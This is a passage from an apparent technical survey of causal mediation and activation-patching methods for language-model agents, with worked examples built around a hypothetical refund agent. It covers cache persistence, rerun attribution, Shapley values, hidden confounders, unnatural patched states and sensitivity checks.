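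At the next turn, the harness sends the transcript again. If the server still has the stored vectors, the patch stays in effect. If it recomputes them from the text, the patch disappears and the old note raises the urgency state at those tokens again, so the patch can affect later turns only through the words the agent wrote under it. These are different effects, and a researcher who doesn't control the storage may measure a mixture of both.

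A simple test shows which case occurred:

1. Patch turn 1, let the agent finish the turn, and save the transcript and the stored keys and values.
2. Compute the next-token probabilities at the start of turn 2 from the stored vectors.
3. Delete the stored vectors, process the same transcript without the patch, and compute the probabilities again.
4. Repeat the comparison for an unpatched episode to see how much recomputation changes by itself.

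If the results of steps 2 and 3 differ by more than they do in the unpatched comparison, the patch has an effect beyond the words. The probabilities from the actual experiment should match one of the two results. If the software gives access to the keys and values, comparing them directly is better.

The control runs carry the opposite risk. Servers usually match stored vectors to new requests by comparing the text, so an unpatched run with the same prompt could receive vectors from a patched one. Separate storage for each run prevents this.

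A persistent patch is the right choice for estimating the excursion effect, because later turns should follow from the changed state. If a company plans to damp the urgency state throughout a conversation, the experiment should instead reapply the patch at every turn.

### Separating the edit from later luck

Causal Agent Replay, an open-source tool that Shah describes, uses the variation between reruns to look for the step that caused a failure. Its basic operation is to resample a step. It keeps all earlier steps, has the same model choose the step again from the same prompt, and runs the episode forward several times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes in these reruns with the recorded outcome and reports confidence intervals. The tool can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model.

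Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and carries out the decision. It wrongly decides to give one 30% of the time, and did so in the recorded run.

| Step resampled | Share of wrong refunds in the reruns | Drop from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deciding | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Carrying out the decision | 1.00 | 0 |

The order lookup seems as important as the decision only because resampling the lookup also resamples the decision. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which assigns the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this episode that step is the decision, because resampling later steps does not prevent the refund.

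This rule is sensible when a single step determines the outcome, but the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose a wrong refund is 95% likely after the decision, and a later check prevents it in the other 5% of runs. With 20 reruns, the effect of resampling the check would rarely be distinguishable from zero, so the rule would usually select the decision. With 1,000 reruns, the effect would be detectable and the rule would select the check.

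Using the same random numbers in the original and the edited run can reduce the noise from later steps. Shah leaves this for future work because it is difficult once the two texts differ. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) does it for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

The sampler adds a random number to the score of every possible next token and chooses the token with the highest sum. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. When two runs use the same numbers, the sampler chooses the same token in both unless the edit has changed the scores enough to give another token the highest sum.

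Surio and colleagues determine each random number from the episode, turn, line and position within the line, so two runs that differ in length at one turn use the same random numbers again at the next. With a single random seed for the whole episode, making the edited reply one token longer would shift the random numbers for all later tokens by one position.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of paired runs. The variance of their difference is 1 − ρ times what it would be with independent random numbers, so with ρ = 0.8, an experiment needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. The estimated average effect is unbiased even if the correlation is weak, provided each run by itself is an ordinary sample from the agent. In the search experiments, the method reduced the share of decisions whose estimated effect had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

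The gains depend on the texts staying together. If the edit changes the next-token probabilities by at most ε at each of L later positions (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens), both continuations are identical with a probability of at least

((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^L

For 500 tokens, this guarantees a 37% chance of identical text if ε = 0.001, but practically nothing if ε = 0.01. Pairing may still help when the texts differ, because they can lead to the same outcome. But the search agents made at most four searches per question, and their tools always returned the same result for the same query. A customer-service episode with 40 turns and a live customer would probably benefit much less from pairing.

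### Dividing a failure among several steps

Resampling one step at a time can't divide responsibility when two steps cause a failure together. Causal Agent Replay divides it using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a result among the players who produced it. Let S be a set of steps that keep their recorded actions while the agent resamples all other steps, and let v(S) be the resulting probability of a bad outcome. A step's Shapley value is the change in v when that step is added to S, averaged over all possible orders of adding the steps one by one.

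Shah tested the method on a synthetic three-step process that ends badly only if the first two steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. We then have

- v(neither step kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(only one of them kept) = 0.30
- v(both kept) = 1

Adding the first step raises v by 0.21 if it is added before the second step and by 0.70 if it is added after. The average is 0.455, and the second step has the same average. The tool estimated 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second, and about 0 for the irrelevant third. Its estimates summed to 0.909, close to the exact total of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Resampling one step at a time gives 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which sum to 1.61, far more than the exact total.

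The same calculation works for patched states. In the earlier example with two notes, reverting the first urgency state would prevent 30.5 wrong refunds per hundred tickets, reverting the second 6.3, and reverting both 33.9. The Shapley values are

- first turn: (30.5 + 33.9 − 6.3)/2 = 29.05
- second turn: (6.3 + 33.9 − 30.5)/2 = 4.85

They add up to 33.9. If either urgency state alone is enough to trigger the refund, each turn gets half of the joint effect, even though reverting only one state changes nothing.

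Long episodes have too many possible sets to evaluate, so the tool samples random orderings and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. It also estimates v(S) again whenever a set recurs, because reusing one noisy estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Combinations that make no sense are a harder problem. If the agent redraws the lookup and finds a different order, a recorded refund for the original order may no longer fit the episode.

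Shah validated both methods only on synthetic processes with a known causal structure, and used mock tools in the demonstrations. The tests are good evidence that the tool computes what it is supposed to. They don't show how useful its results are for real agents, where the correct way to divide up a failure isn't known.

### Why failed runs need an unedited replay

Researchers often study failed runs, edit a turn and check whether the agent now succeeds. If an agent makes a wrong refund in 30% of runs and we select only those runs, the recorded failure rate is 100%. Rerunning those episodes from the start without an edit would lower the rate to about 30%. An edit that does nothing would therefore seem to prevent 70 wrong refunds per hundred reruns. The correct comparison is between edited and unedited reruns from the same turn.

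Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They selected 237 conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece and the model did worse than when it got the whole task at once. Using a procedure they call Turn Surgery, they replaced one of the model's replies in each rerun with "Acknowledged", replayed the recorded user messages, and let the model write all its later replies again. This produced 1,440 valid reruns.

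At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of the conversations. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of replacements raised the score, 10.8% lowered it and 57.6% left it unchanged. The replaced reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

The 63.7% is hard to interpret because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If each rerun had a 10% chance of improving by luck, 47% of conversations would improve at least once even if no edit helped. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which reduces random variation, but the outputs of hosted models still vary. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 71.7% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

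They therefore added an unedited replay for 40 conversations with the model Qwen3-14B. Across 219 pairs of reruns, the edited version did better in 57, worse in 35 and equally well in 127. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). This is much better evidence that some earlier replies did harm, although it covers only one of the five models. The average gain over the recorded runs was 0.148 for the full set of conversations, but that is a different sample, so the difference between the two gains doesn't measure the role of luck.

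The user messages came from a log, so these results include a replacement's effect on the model's later replies, but not the effect it would have had on the user's later messages.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. A language model that has seen the failure proposes three corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. But if an agent succeeds on 20% of unedited reruns, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 49% of the time. A good correction can also add information that the agent lacked, so its success shows that the step is a good place for a repair, but not necessarily that the step caused the failure.

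On three of the four benchmarks, a model also predicted the outcome of each correction instead of the agent carrying the correction out. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that this reliance on prediction carried over to language-model agents from physical environments, where nobody can go back and try the alternative. With software agents, researchers often can, and their results are more convincing when they do.

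Even with many reruns, it can be hard to tell which turns mattered. Zhang (2026) examined this problem in *Credit Without Ground Truth* for "credit signals", scores meant to show how much each step contributed to an agent's success. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld. Zhang took four turns from each of 43 episodes, for a total of 172. For each turn, Zhang ran 16 continuations from the original action and 16 from each of four alternatives, then repeated the whole procedure with independent random seeds. This produced 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

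The effect of a turn was the success rate after the original action minus the average rate after the four alternatives. The effects from the two sets of runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330 (95% interval 0.134 to 0.517), probably because a few large effects reproduce well while the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of one turn's effect is about 14 percentage points. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

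Zhang also separated the value of finding a better action from the value of finding the right turn. For each of 30 failed episodes, Zhang used a credit signal to choose a turn, one set of runs to choose the best alternative action at that turn, and a second set to measure that action's success. The alternatives did 8.5 points better than rerunning the original action at the same turn (interval 0.6 to 20.6), but only 3.3 points better than alternatives chosen the same way at random turns (−2.1 to 13.3). The experiment therefore shows that a different action can rescue some episodes, but it does not show that the credit signal identifies better turns for intervention than random selection does.

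### Changing internal states during a run

In the experiments so far, researchers changed words or actions, but Li and colleagues also examined the internal states of Qwen3-14B. Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the score changed the activations at later user messages slightly more than replacements that had no effect. To test whether these changes mattered, the researchers kept the edited conversation but patched in the original conversation's activations once, at the last user message. If the activations there carried the benefit, the patch should remove it. The resulting drop in score would be a total indirect effect of the edit.

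Li and colleagues reported this test for tasks in which the model describes a table in words, using 33 pairs of replacements and then a new group of 43. The effects had the same sign in both groups in 29 of 40 layers, but in the new group, the confidence intervals for the layer ranges chosen in advance included zero. They rightly conclude that they haven't established mediation. A single patch at the last message could also miss a benefit that reaches the reply through other tokens.

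A patch can also persist without changing what the agent does. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied a customer-service agent based on Qwen3-32B. They built a probe that predicts whether one tool call uses the result of an earlier one, as when the agent looks up a user and then uses the user's number to find an order. The probe's AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.792 for predictions based only on the order of the calls.

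They then patched the activations at an earlier call with those from another episode and let the change carry forward through the stored keys and values. Patching at layer 57 moved the probe's reading at a later, unpatched call towards the other episode by 0.0082 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0113). Patching at layer 41 moved it the other way. The agent's next tool call did not change in any of the 80 pairs of episodes. Results were similar with Llama-3.3-70B, though the reading shifted more, and again no calls changed.

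This shows that the patch persisted and affected a later state. A mediated effect also requires that state to affect the action, and that effect is missing. The shift may have been too small to change a call, or the agent may not use what the probe measures.

Lorè and colleagues changed behaviour much more by intervening at every round. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they calculated the difference between a model's average activations for messages about mutual benefit and for messages about its partner's self-interest. They removed the direction of this difference from the activations whenever the model chose a move, left its messages unedited, and let both players continue the game. They compared each of 60 edited games with an unedited game that used the same random seed.

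Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B raised the share of rounds in which the model changed its move from 6% to 70%. The model kept alternating but remained confident in each move, so its choices had not become random. In Falcon 3 7B, the largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20.

The immediate effect was a poor guide to the effect on a whole game. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations changed its preference for the next move about equally at layers 18 and 20. Removing the direction throughout the game raised switching by 9.9 points at layer 20 but by only 1.6 points at layer 18, which could be chance. Adding and removing a direction are different interventions, but the comparison suggests that researchers should test long-run effects by running the game.

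The large effect at layer 22 doesn't show that this direction is special, because the researchers didn't test the effect of removing random directions in complete games. They used random directions of the same size only as a comparison for added directions. They also changed the state at every round, so the result is a joint effect of all ten rounds. Because they removed the direction instead of setting it to its value in a game without messages, the result isn't the indirect effect of the messages.

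Some outcomes, such as writing in verse or flattering the user, are also spread over a long reply, and a score based on one token would miss most of them. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of inputs and long responses that differ in the behaviour of interest. They measure how strongly each component mediates the difference, then steer the strongest ones. In tests on refusal, sycophancy and writing style in three models, this worked better than choosing components with probes when they steered only a few attention heads. For the refund agent, one could use a similar method to look for components that make a whole reply sound like a promise.

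### Later decisions and the environment's response

Changing an action may change an episode's outcome because agents make different decisions later or because the environment develops differently. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects. In its example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The estimated probability that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10 is 0.82.

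To find the part of the effect that goes through later decisions, they keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have acted following the override. This raises the probability of success by 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, goes through the patient's condition.

In the notation used here, the override is the intervention and the later decisions are the mediator. The first part is the pure indirect effect, θ^{01} − θ^{00}, and the second is the total direct effect, θ^{11} − θ^{01}. The environment's share therefore includes any interaction between the two routes. Changing the intervention while holding all later decisions at their recorded values would give the pure direct effect, which excludes the interaction.

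Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, and the AI gets the larger share. They divide the second part according to how much knowing the randomness at each step would reduce the uncertainty about that part. Almost all of the second part goes to the patient's condition at step 13.

These figures describe one recorded episode, so they depend on what the same luck would have produced after a different action. Suppose 50% of patients recover with one treatment and 70% with another, and a certain patient did not recover with the first. If everyone who would recover with the first treatment would also recover with the second, this patient would have had a 40% chance of recovering with the second. If the outcomes under the two treatments are independent, the chance would have been 70%. The recovery rates alone are consistent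 with any chance from 40% to 100%.

Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a fixed order, which they call noise monotonicity. They also assume that the random influences on different steps are independent. Data on what happened can't refute noise monotonicity, because any process of the kind they study can be represented in a way that satisfies it.

For a software agent, the researcher can log the random numbers and reuse them after the change. The predicted behavior then depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, so two samplers with identical probabilities can give different predictions from the same random numbers. The average total effect is the same for both, but its split between later decisions and the environment may differ. Live customers have no random numbers to log, so their part of the episode still requires an assumption about luck.

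## Hidden common causes and unnatural states in learned models

Hidden common causes are a familiar problem in medicine, where nobody can measure everything about a patient. They can also be a problem in a mediation analysis of a language model agent, even though researchers can save every activation, because the analysis adjusts only for the variables it includes and usually leaves out nearly all of the model.

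### Where the hidden causes come from

A probe reduces a large activation to one number. The two models in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) each have 32 layers with 4,096 residual-stream numbers per token in each layer, or about 131,000 per token in total. An urgency score from such a model would be a weighted sum of 4,096 of these numbers. The others might represent that the customer is angry, or that the agent has already apologised twice. Either could raise the urgency score and also affect the refund through activations that the probe ignores.

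This can't happen if the output depends on the recorded states alone. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, build such networks by converting the last layer of an existing network into one vector per human-readable concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft, and computing the action only from these vectors. They prove that the vectors and the action then have no hidden common cause, provided that any randomness in the output stage is independent of everything before it. This is because once the vectors are fixed, only that independent randomness can change the action.

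However, the direct effect in such a network is zero by construction, as it is when a researcher records a whole layer, so the split into direct and indirect effects is uninformative. A small summary like the urgency score allows an informative split, but it also allows confounding, which a complete record rules out.

A mediator may not represent the concept it is labeled with, even when hidden causes have been ruled out. When Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to an aircraft controller, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect. It still carried 28.2% when they added training objectives that reward concepts for having the right causal effects.

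Words the agent writes between the intervention and the measurement can also confound the analysis, like the early promise that raises the average urgency of a whole reply. Andrews and Didelez explain that recording such an intermediate confounder doesn't solve the problem.

Users, tools and other agents have states that nobody logs. For example, an overloaded payment service may return slow, incomplete replies that raise the agent's urgency state, and the same overload may later block refunds. If a second language model plays the customer, its private instructions could affect both the tone of its messages and how hard it pushes for a refund.

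### An example in which every effect is zero

Let U be an unrecorded state present in half of all episodes. U makes both a high urgency state and a wrong refund more likely. Neither the note nor the urgency state affects refunds.

| Hidden state (U) | Share with high urgency, no note | Share with high urgency, note | Share of wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Present | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

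The wrong-refund rate is 0.30 with or without a note, so a randomised comparison correctly gives a total effect of zero. The trouble starts when an analyst who doesn't know about U compares the episodes that have a note:

- The state is high in 70% of them. U is present in 0.45/0.70, or 64%, of these, so their refund rate is 0.357.
- The state is low in 30% of them. U is present in 0.05/0.30, or 17%, of these, so their refund rate is 0.167.

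Without a note, the state is high in 30% of episodes and low in 70%. The mediation formula therefore gives

θ^{10} = 0.7 × 0.167 + 0.3 × 0.357 = 0.224

The total indirect effect appears to be 0.300 − 0.224 = 0.076, and the pure direct effect appears to be 0.224 − 0.300 = −0.076. The pure indirect effect also comes out at 0.076, so agreement between the total and pure indirect effects does not show that either is correct.

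The analyst might conclude that the note causes 7.6 wrong refunds per hundred tickets through urgency and prevents the same number in some other way. More data would only make this conclusion look more certain. With a fair coin and the multiply robust estimator, the 95% interval for the indirect effect would narrow from about 0.043 to 0.109 with 1,000 episodes to about 0.066 to 0.087 with 10,000.

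Setting the state directly would reveal the mistake, because the refund rate would be 0.30 for every combination of note and state. Recording U and adjusting for it would remove the false effect, but adjusting for a rough measurement of U would remove only part of it. If a second probe detects U correctly in 80% of episodes and its errors are random, adjusting for that probe reduces the false effect from 0.076 to about 0.056.

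### When the transcript determines the state

Adjusting for the complete transcript removes the hidden causes, because users and tools can influence the model only through the text it reads, but it creates a different problem. The argument below is an inference from Qian's assumptions for mobile-health data, not a result from his paper.

Suppose H_t contains every token the model has read, the wording of the note is fixed, and the software always adds numbers in the same order. The probe reads the state before the agent samples any of its reply. The state is then a fixed function of the history and the note:

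M_t = g(H_t, A_t)

Sequential ignorability of M_t holds trivially. Given the history, M_t(b) = g(H_t, b) is a constant and is therefore independent of Y(a, m). This is true even when a and b differ, so the cross-world part of the assumption also holds.

Positivity also fails completely, because P(M_t = m | H_t, A_t = a) is 1 for m = g(H_t, a) and 0 for every other state.

To calculate θ_t^{10}, we need the average score at each history H_t for episodes with a note and the state g(H_t, 0). But with a note, the state is always g(H_t, 1), so these episodes exist only at histories where the note leaves the state unchanged, and the indirect effect there is zero. The data contain no information about the average we need at histories where the note changes the state.

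An estimator may still return a number, but the number can be wrong. In the first refund example, suppose the note never lowers the urgency state, so it raises the state on 60% of tickets, leaves it low on 20% and leaves it high on 20%. Suppose also that the refund rates in the table apply to all three groups. If the analyst's models include the exact transcript, then for tickets where the note changes the state, the state reveals whether the ticket got a note, and those tickets get a weight of zero. The weighting estimate of θ^{10} is then 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16 instead of 0.28, and the total indirect effect appears to be 0.36 instead of 0.24. A plug-in estimate could take any value, because it would depend entirely on how the outcome model extrapolates.

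One option is to coarsen the history, for example by replacing the transcript with the refund size and a three-level rating of the customer's anger. But tickets with the same summary then differ in urgency because of text the summary omits, such as a mention of a lawyer, which reintroduces hidden common causes.

The other way is to add noise. The harness can push the activations a random distance along the probe's direction and log that distance, so that identical transcripts produce different states for a reason unrelated to the refund. The noise has to be about as large as the note's effect on the state. If the note moves the state by Δ and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is e^{−Δ²/σ²} times the number of episodes with notes. This factor is 37% if σ equals Δ, but less than 2% if σ is half of Δ. Noise this large may push the model into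 states it rarely or never reaches by itself, which is also a major concern about activation patching.

### States the model never reaches

A researcher who patches activations can create the combinations that the recorded data lack. The model will compute an output from any activations, so the researcher can't tell from the output that a combination never occurs naturally.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the natural values for some kind of input fill a disc of radius r. If a patch takes the horizontal coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, r), both measured from the centre, the result is (r, r). This point lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is r√2.

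By the general theorem, which holds in any number of dimensions, patching can move a state out of a region unless the region contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. A convex region, which has no dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a refund agent, urgency and anger might usually rise and fall together, so the natural states would form a narrow diagonal band. Patching high urgency into a calm ticket would then produce a state outside the band.

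The theorem guarantees only that some patches leave the region. If natural points filled the disc evenly and we paired them at random, about 9.5% of patches would land outside.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three common methods in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions
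- sparse autoencoders, when the researcher replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to swap between two runs

The researchers compared activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to turn it into another. For all three methods, altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

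An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if later computation ignores what is unnatural about it. For instance, if the next step multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to h does not change the result. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusual size does not affect their output.

A patch can also produce the expected behaviour by an unnatural mechanism. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, class-B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class-B inputs changes the answer to A, but only by activating unit 3, so a researcher can't learn from this result how the network normally recognises class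 A.

In an extended version of this network, the patched input still gets the answer A in some contexts, but in others it gets a third answer, C, which natural inputs would not get there. A test in one context can therefore miss a change that appears in another. For agents, every later turn is a new context, so a patch that leaves the next action unchanged might still alter an action ten turns later.

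To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural ones with the intended properties. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS produced more natural activations without losing accuracy. In small synthetic networks, the distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in how well the learned directions worked on new classes. This suggests distance is worth measuring, although a small distance doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms.

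Mediation analysis cannot entirely avoid unnatural states. Y(1, M(0)) mixes two conditions, so even a perfect patch may produce activations unlike any natural ones. When it does, the result is still the correct value of θ^{10} for that patch, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary wrong refunds happen by the same mechanism.

### Many ways to set one readout

The notation Y(a, m) assumes that it doesn't matter how the mediator gets the value m. This is often false for a probe score. Suppose the score is the sum of two activations, x_1 + x_2, and we want to raise it by 2. We could add 2 to x_1, add 2 to x_2, or add 10 to x_1 and subtract 8 from x_2. If the agent's preference for a refund equals x_1, these changes raise the preference by 2, 0 and 10. In a layer with 4,096 activations, there are 4,095 independent directions in which the state can move without changing the score.

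Researchers often make the smallest change to the activations that produces the target probe score, which means moving them along the probe's weights. This is a reasonable default, but a real note may move the activations in a different direction. An alternative is to run the ticket with and without the note, then move the activations along the difference between the two runs until the score reaches its target. This keeps the edit close to what the note does, but it also carries over some of the note's other effects.

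Different edits can have the same effect on an agent's behaviour, so the behaviour isn't always enough to tell which edit is right. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small edits. If a change to the activations has no effect on the output, adding it to a steering vector gives a different vector that works equally well.

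They then steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors. In the main test, the random vectors changed the average trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. In a further test with 50 random directions per trait, the average change exceeded their threshold of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in one.

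These experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. The random vectors had length 1, which may be small compared with the steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that two methods of extracting a sentiment vector gave nearly opposite directions in one model but similar behaviour. They take this as evidence that many vectors are equivalent, but the behaviour could also be similar because neither vector had much effect.

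### Checking the result

Four checks help to detect these problems. Sensitivity analysis is the easiest place to start because it requires only the recorded data and an assumption about how strong a hidden cause might be. *MediPFN* uses a formula that VanderWeele published in 2010 for a yes-or-no hidden cause U:

true indirect effect − estimated indirect effect = Σ_m γ(m) × δ(m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

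Here, γ(m) is how much U raises the average score among episodes with a note and state m, and δ(m) is how much more common U is with a note than without one among episodes in state m. (If the analysis adjusts for a history, the formula applies within each history, and the analyst averages the results.)

In the example where every effect is zero, γ is 0.4 in both states. U is present in 64% of high-state episodes with a note and 83% of those without one, so δ is −0.19. δ is negative because the note can produce a high state, so a high state is weaker evidence of U when there is a note. δ is also −0.19 in the low state, so the correction is 0.4 × (−0.19) = −0.076, which removes the false effect exactly.

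An analyst who doesn't know U can choose upper limits G and D for the sizes of γ and δ and widen the confidence interval by G × D on each side. In one of *MediPFN*'s simulations, the original interval was 0.924 to 1.858. With G = 1.563 and D = 0.213, it became 0.592 to 2.191, which still excludes zero, so a hidden cause of that strength could not account for the whole effect.

The result fails this check if a plausible hidden cause would extend the interval to zero. With 1,000 episodes in the example above, G = 0.4 and D = 0.11 would be enough. To judge what is plausible, the analyst can calculate γ and δ for a recorded variable, such as the customer's anger, and ask whether an unrecorded one could be as strong.

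Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for common causes that act in different conditions, like the unrecorded deadlines discussed earlier. But VanderWeele's formula gives the right correction in that example. Deadlines matter only in the high state, where γ is 1 and δ is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Half the tickets have a high state without a note, so the correction is −0.25, which equals the entire error.

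If the estimate survives, the researcher next compares it with a direct patch, using the same tickets and readout and scoring the agent's next action. In the example, the statistical estimate would be 0.076, while patching each ticket's untreated state into the run with the note would change nothing. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, at least one of the two methods has produced a wrong result.

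Observed contributions can differ greatly from the results of patching. Nadaf studied reward models, which rate replies with a single number and help to train other models. That number is a weighted sum of the final activations, which are a sum of the components' outputs, so each component has a definite share of the rating. Nadaf compared these shares with the effects of patching on about 695 pairs of replies per model. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. The shares are not mediation estimates, but the comparison shows that an exact breakdown of an output can be a misleading guide to the effect of changing a component.

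Accurate probes can fail this check too. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe identified the direction of cause and effect from a model's activations with an accuracy of at least 0.94, but swapping the one-number readout had no detectable effect on the model's answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether interventions could change the digit that a model carries to the next column in arithmetic. After steering with probes failed, Boundless DAS was tested on 64 pairs of problems and produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

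The readout may be relevant even if a patch has no effect, because the model may keep a copy of the information elsewhere or the patch may be too small. A patch with a large effect may have that effect only because it creates an unnatural state, so the researcher should also measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

Nadaf's software uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) is then about 2 from the average, while (2, −2) is about 9 away, even though each coordinate taken alone is equally ordinary in both points.

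The software flags patches that lie far from natural activations by this measure, and labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. These labels are useful only as a warning, because a genuine mediator also has a large effect, and a patch with no immediate effect may change later behaviour. Any fixed cutoff would also depend on how the distance is scaled. In 4,096 dimensions, natural activations have a typical unscaled distance of √4,096 = 64. It is better to compare patched activations with natural ones that weren't used to fit the averages and correlations, preferably from the same turn, since activations can drift during an episode. A patch fails this check if its distance is well outside the natural range.

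Random-direction controls test whether the edit's effect depends on its direction or only on its size. The researcher repeats the edit with the same length in random directions and compares the effects. If the random edits change the refund rate about as much as the urgency edit does, the result is not evidence that urgency matters. The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With twenty random edits, as in the robot study mentioned earlier, an urgency edit that is no different from a random one still has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect.

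Random directions can be a weak baseline, because later layers may ignore most of them. A harder test uses the differences between the activations of randomly chosen pairs of real tickets, scaled to the length of the urgency edit. These differences follow directions in which the model's activations normally vary, so an urgency edit that clearly outperforms them is much better evidence than one that outperforms only random directions.

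## Effects and meanings that change from turn to turn

A hundred episodes of 40 turns each contain 4,000 turns but only a hundred examples of turn 17. To use all 4,000 to estimate how a note changes the urgency state, an analyst has to assume that the effect is the same at every turn, which is called the stationarity assumption. Analysts usually combine it with the Markov assumption, that the present situation contains everything from the past that matters for what happens next. If both hold, turn 3 and turn 30 are two observations of the same process.

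Stationarity also lets analysts draw conclusions about episodes longer than any on record. In *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis Under a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2023) let the relations between treatment, mediators and outcome vary over a fixed number of time points. For a process that continues indefinitely, they require these relations to stay constant, because otherwise the analyst would have to guess how the system behaves after the last observation.

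### Immediate and delayed effects

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, build on both assumptions. In their mediated Markov decision process, each step t has four parts:

1. The process is in a situation S_t. (Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the state, but "situation" avoids confusion with the model's internal state.)
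2. A policy chooses the intervention A_t, with probabilities that depend only on S_t.
3. The mediator M_t follows from S_t, A_t and chance.
4. An immediate outcome R_t and the next situation S_{t+1} follow from S_t, A_t, M_t and chance.

The outcome R_t is scored at every turn, unlike the final score Y. For a support agent, R_t could be whether the agent makes an unauthorised promise at turn t. The total effect is the long-run average difference in R_t between a target policy and a control policy.

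Ge and colleagues divide this effect by moving from one policy to the other in four steps. The table uses invented numbers to compare having a note at every turn with having none.

| Notes before turn t | Earlier urgency states drawn as if | Note at turn t | Urgency state at turn t drawn as if | Promises at turn t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | With notes | Yes | With a note | 0.40 |
| Yes | With notes | No | With a note | 0.35 |
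| Yes | With notes | No | Without a note | 0.27 |
| No | With notes | No | Without a note | 0.15 |
| No | Without notes | No | Without a note | 0.10 |

The differences between successive rows are

- the immediate direct effect, 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05
- the immediate mediated effect, 0.35 − 0.27 = 0.08
- the delayed direct effect, 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12
- the delayed mediated effect, 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05

The effects add up to the total of 0.30. With a single turn, the two immediate effects are the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. For the delayed effects, Ge and colleagues draw the earlier states as in Zheng and van der Laan's variant, so a route from a note through a customer's demand to the next urgency state counts toward the delayed direct effect. Urgency can therefore play an important role even when the delayed direct effect is large.

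Stationarity makes the estimation manageable because Ge and colleagues can weight each turn by how common its situation is under the policy of interest, relative to the recorded data, instead of multiplying weights across turns. If angry customers account for 40% of turns under constant notes and 20% in the data, each of those turns gets a weight of 2, whether it is turn 3 or turn 300. The weight also includes a ratio for the current intervention, and sometimes one for the mediator, but none for earlier turns.

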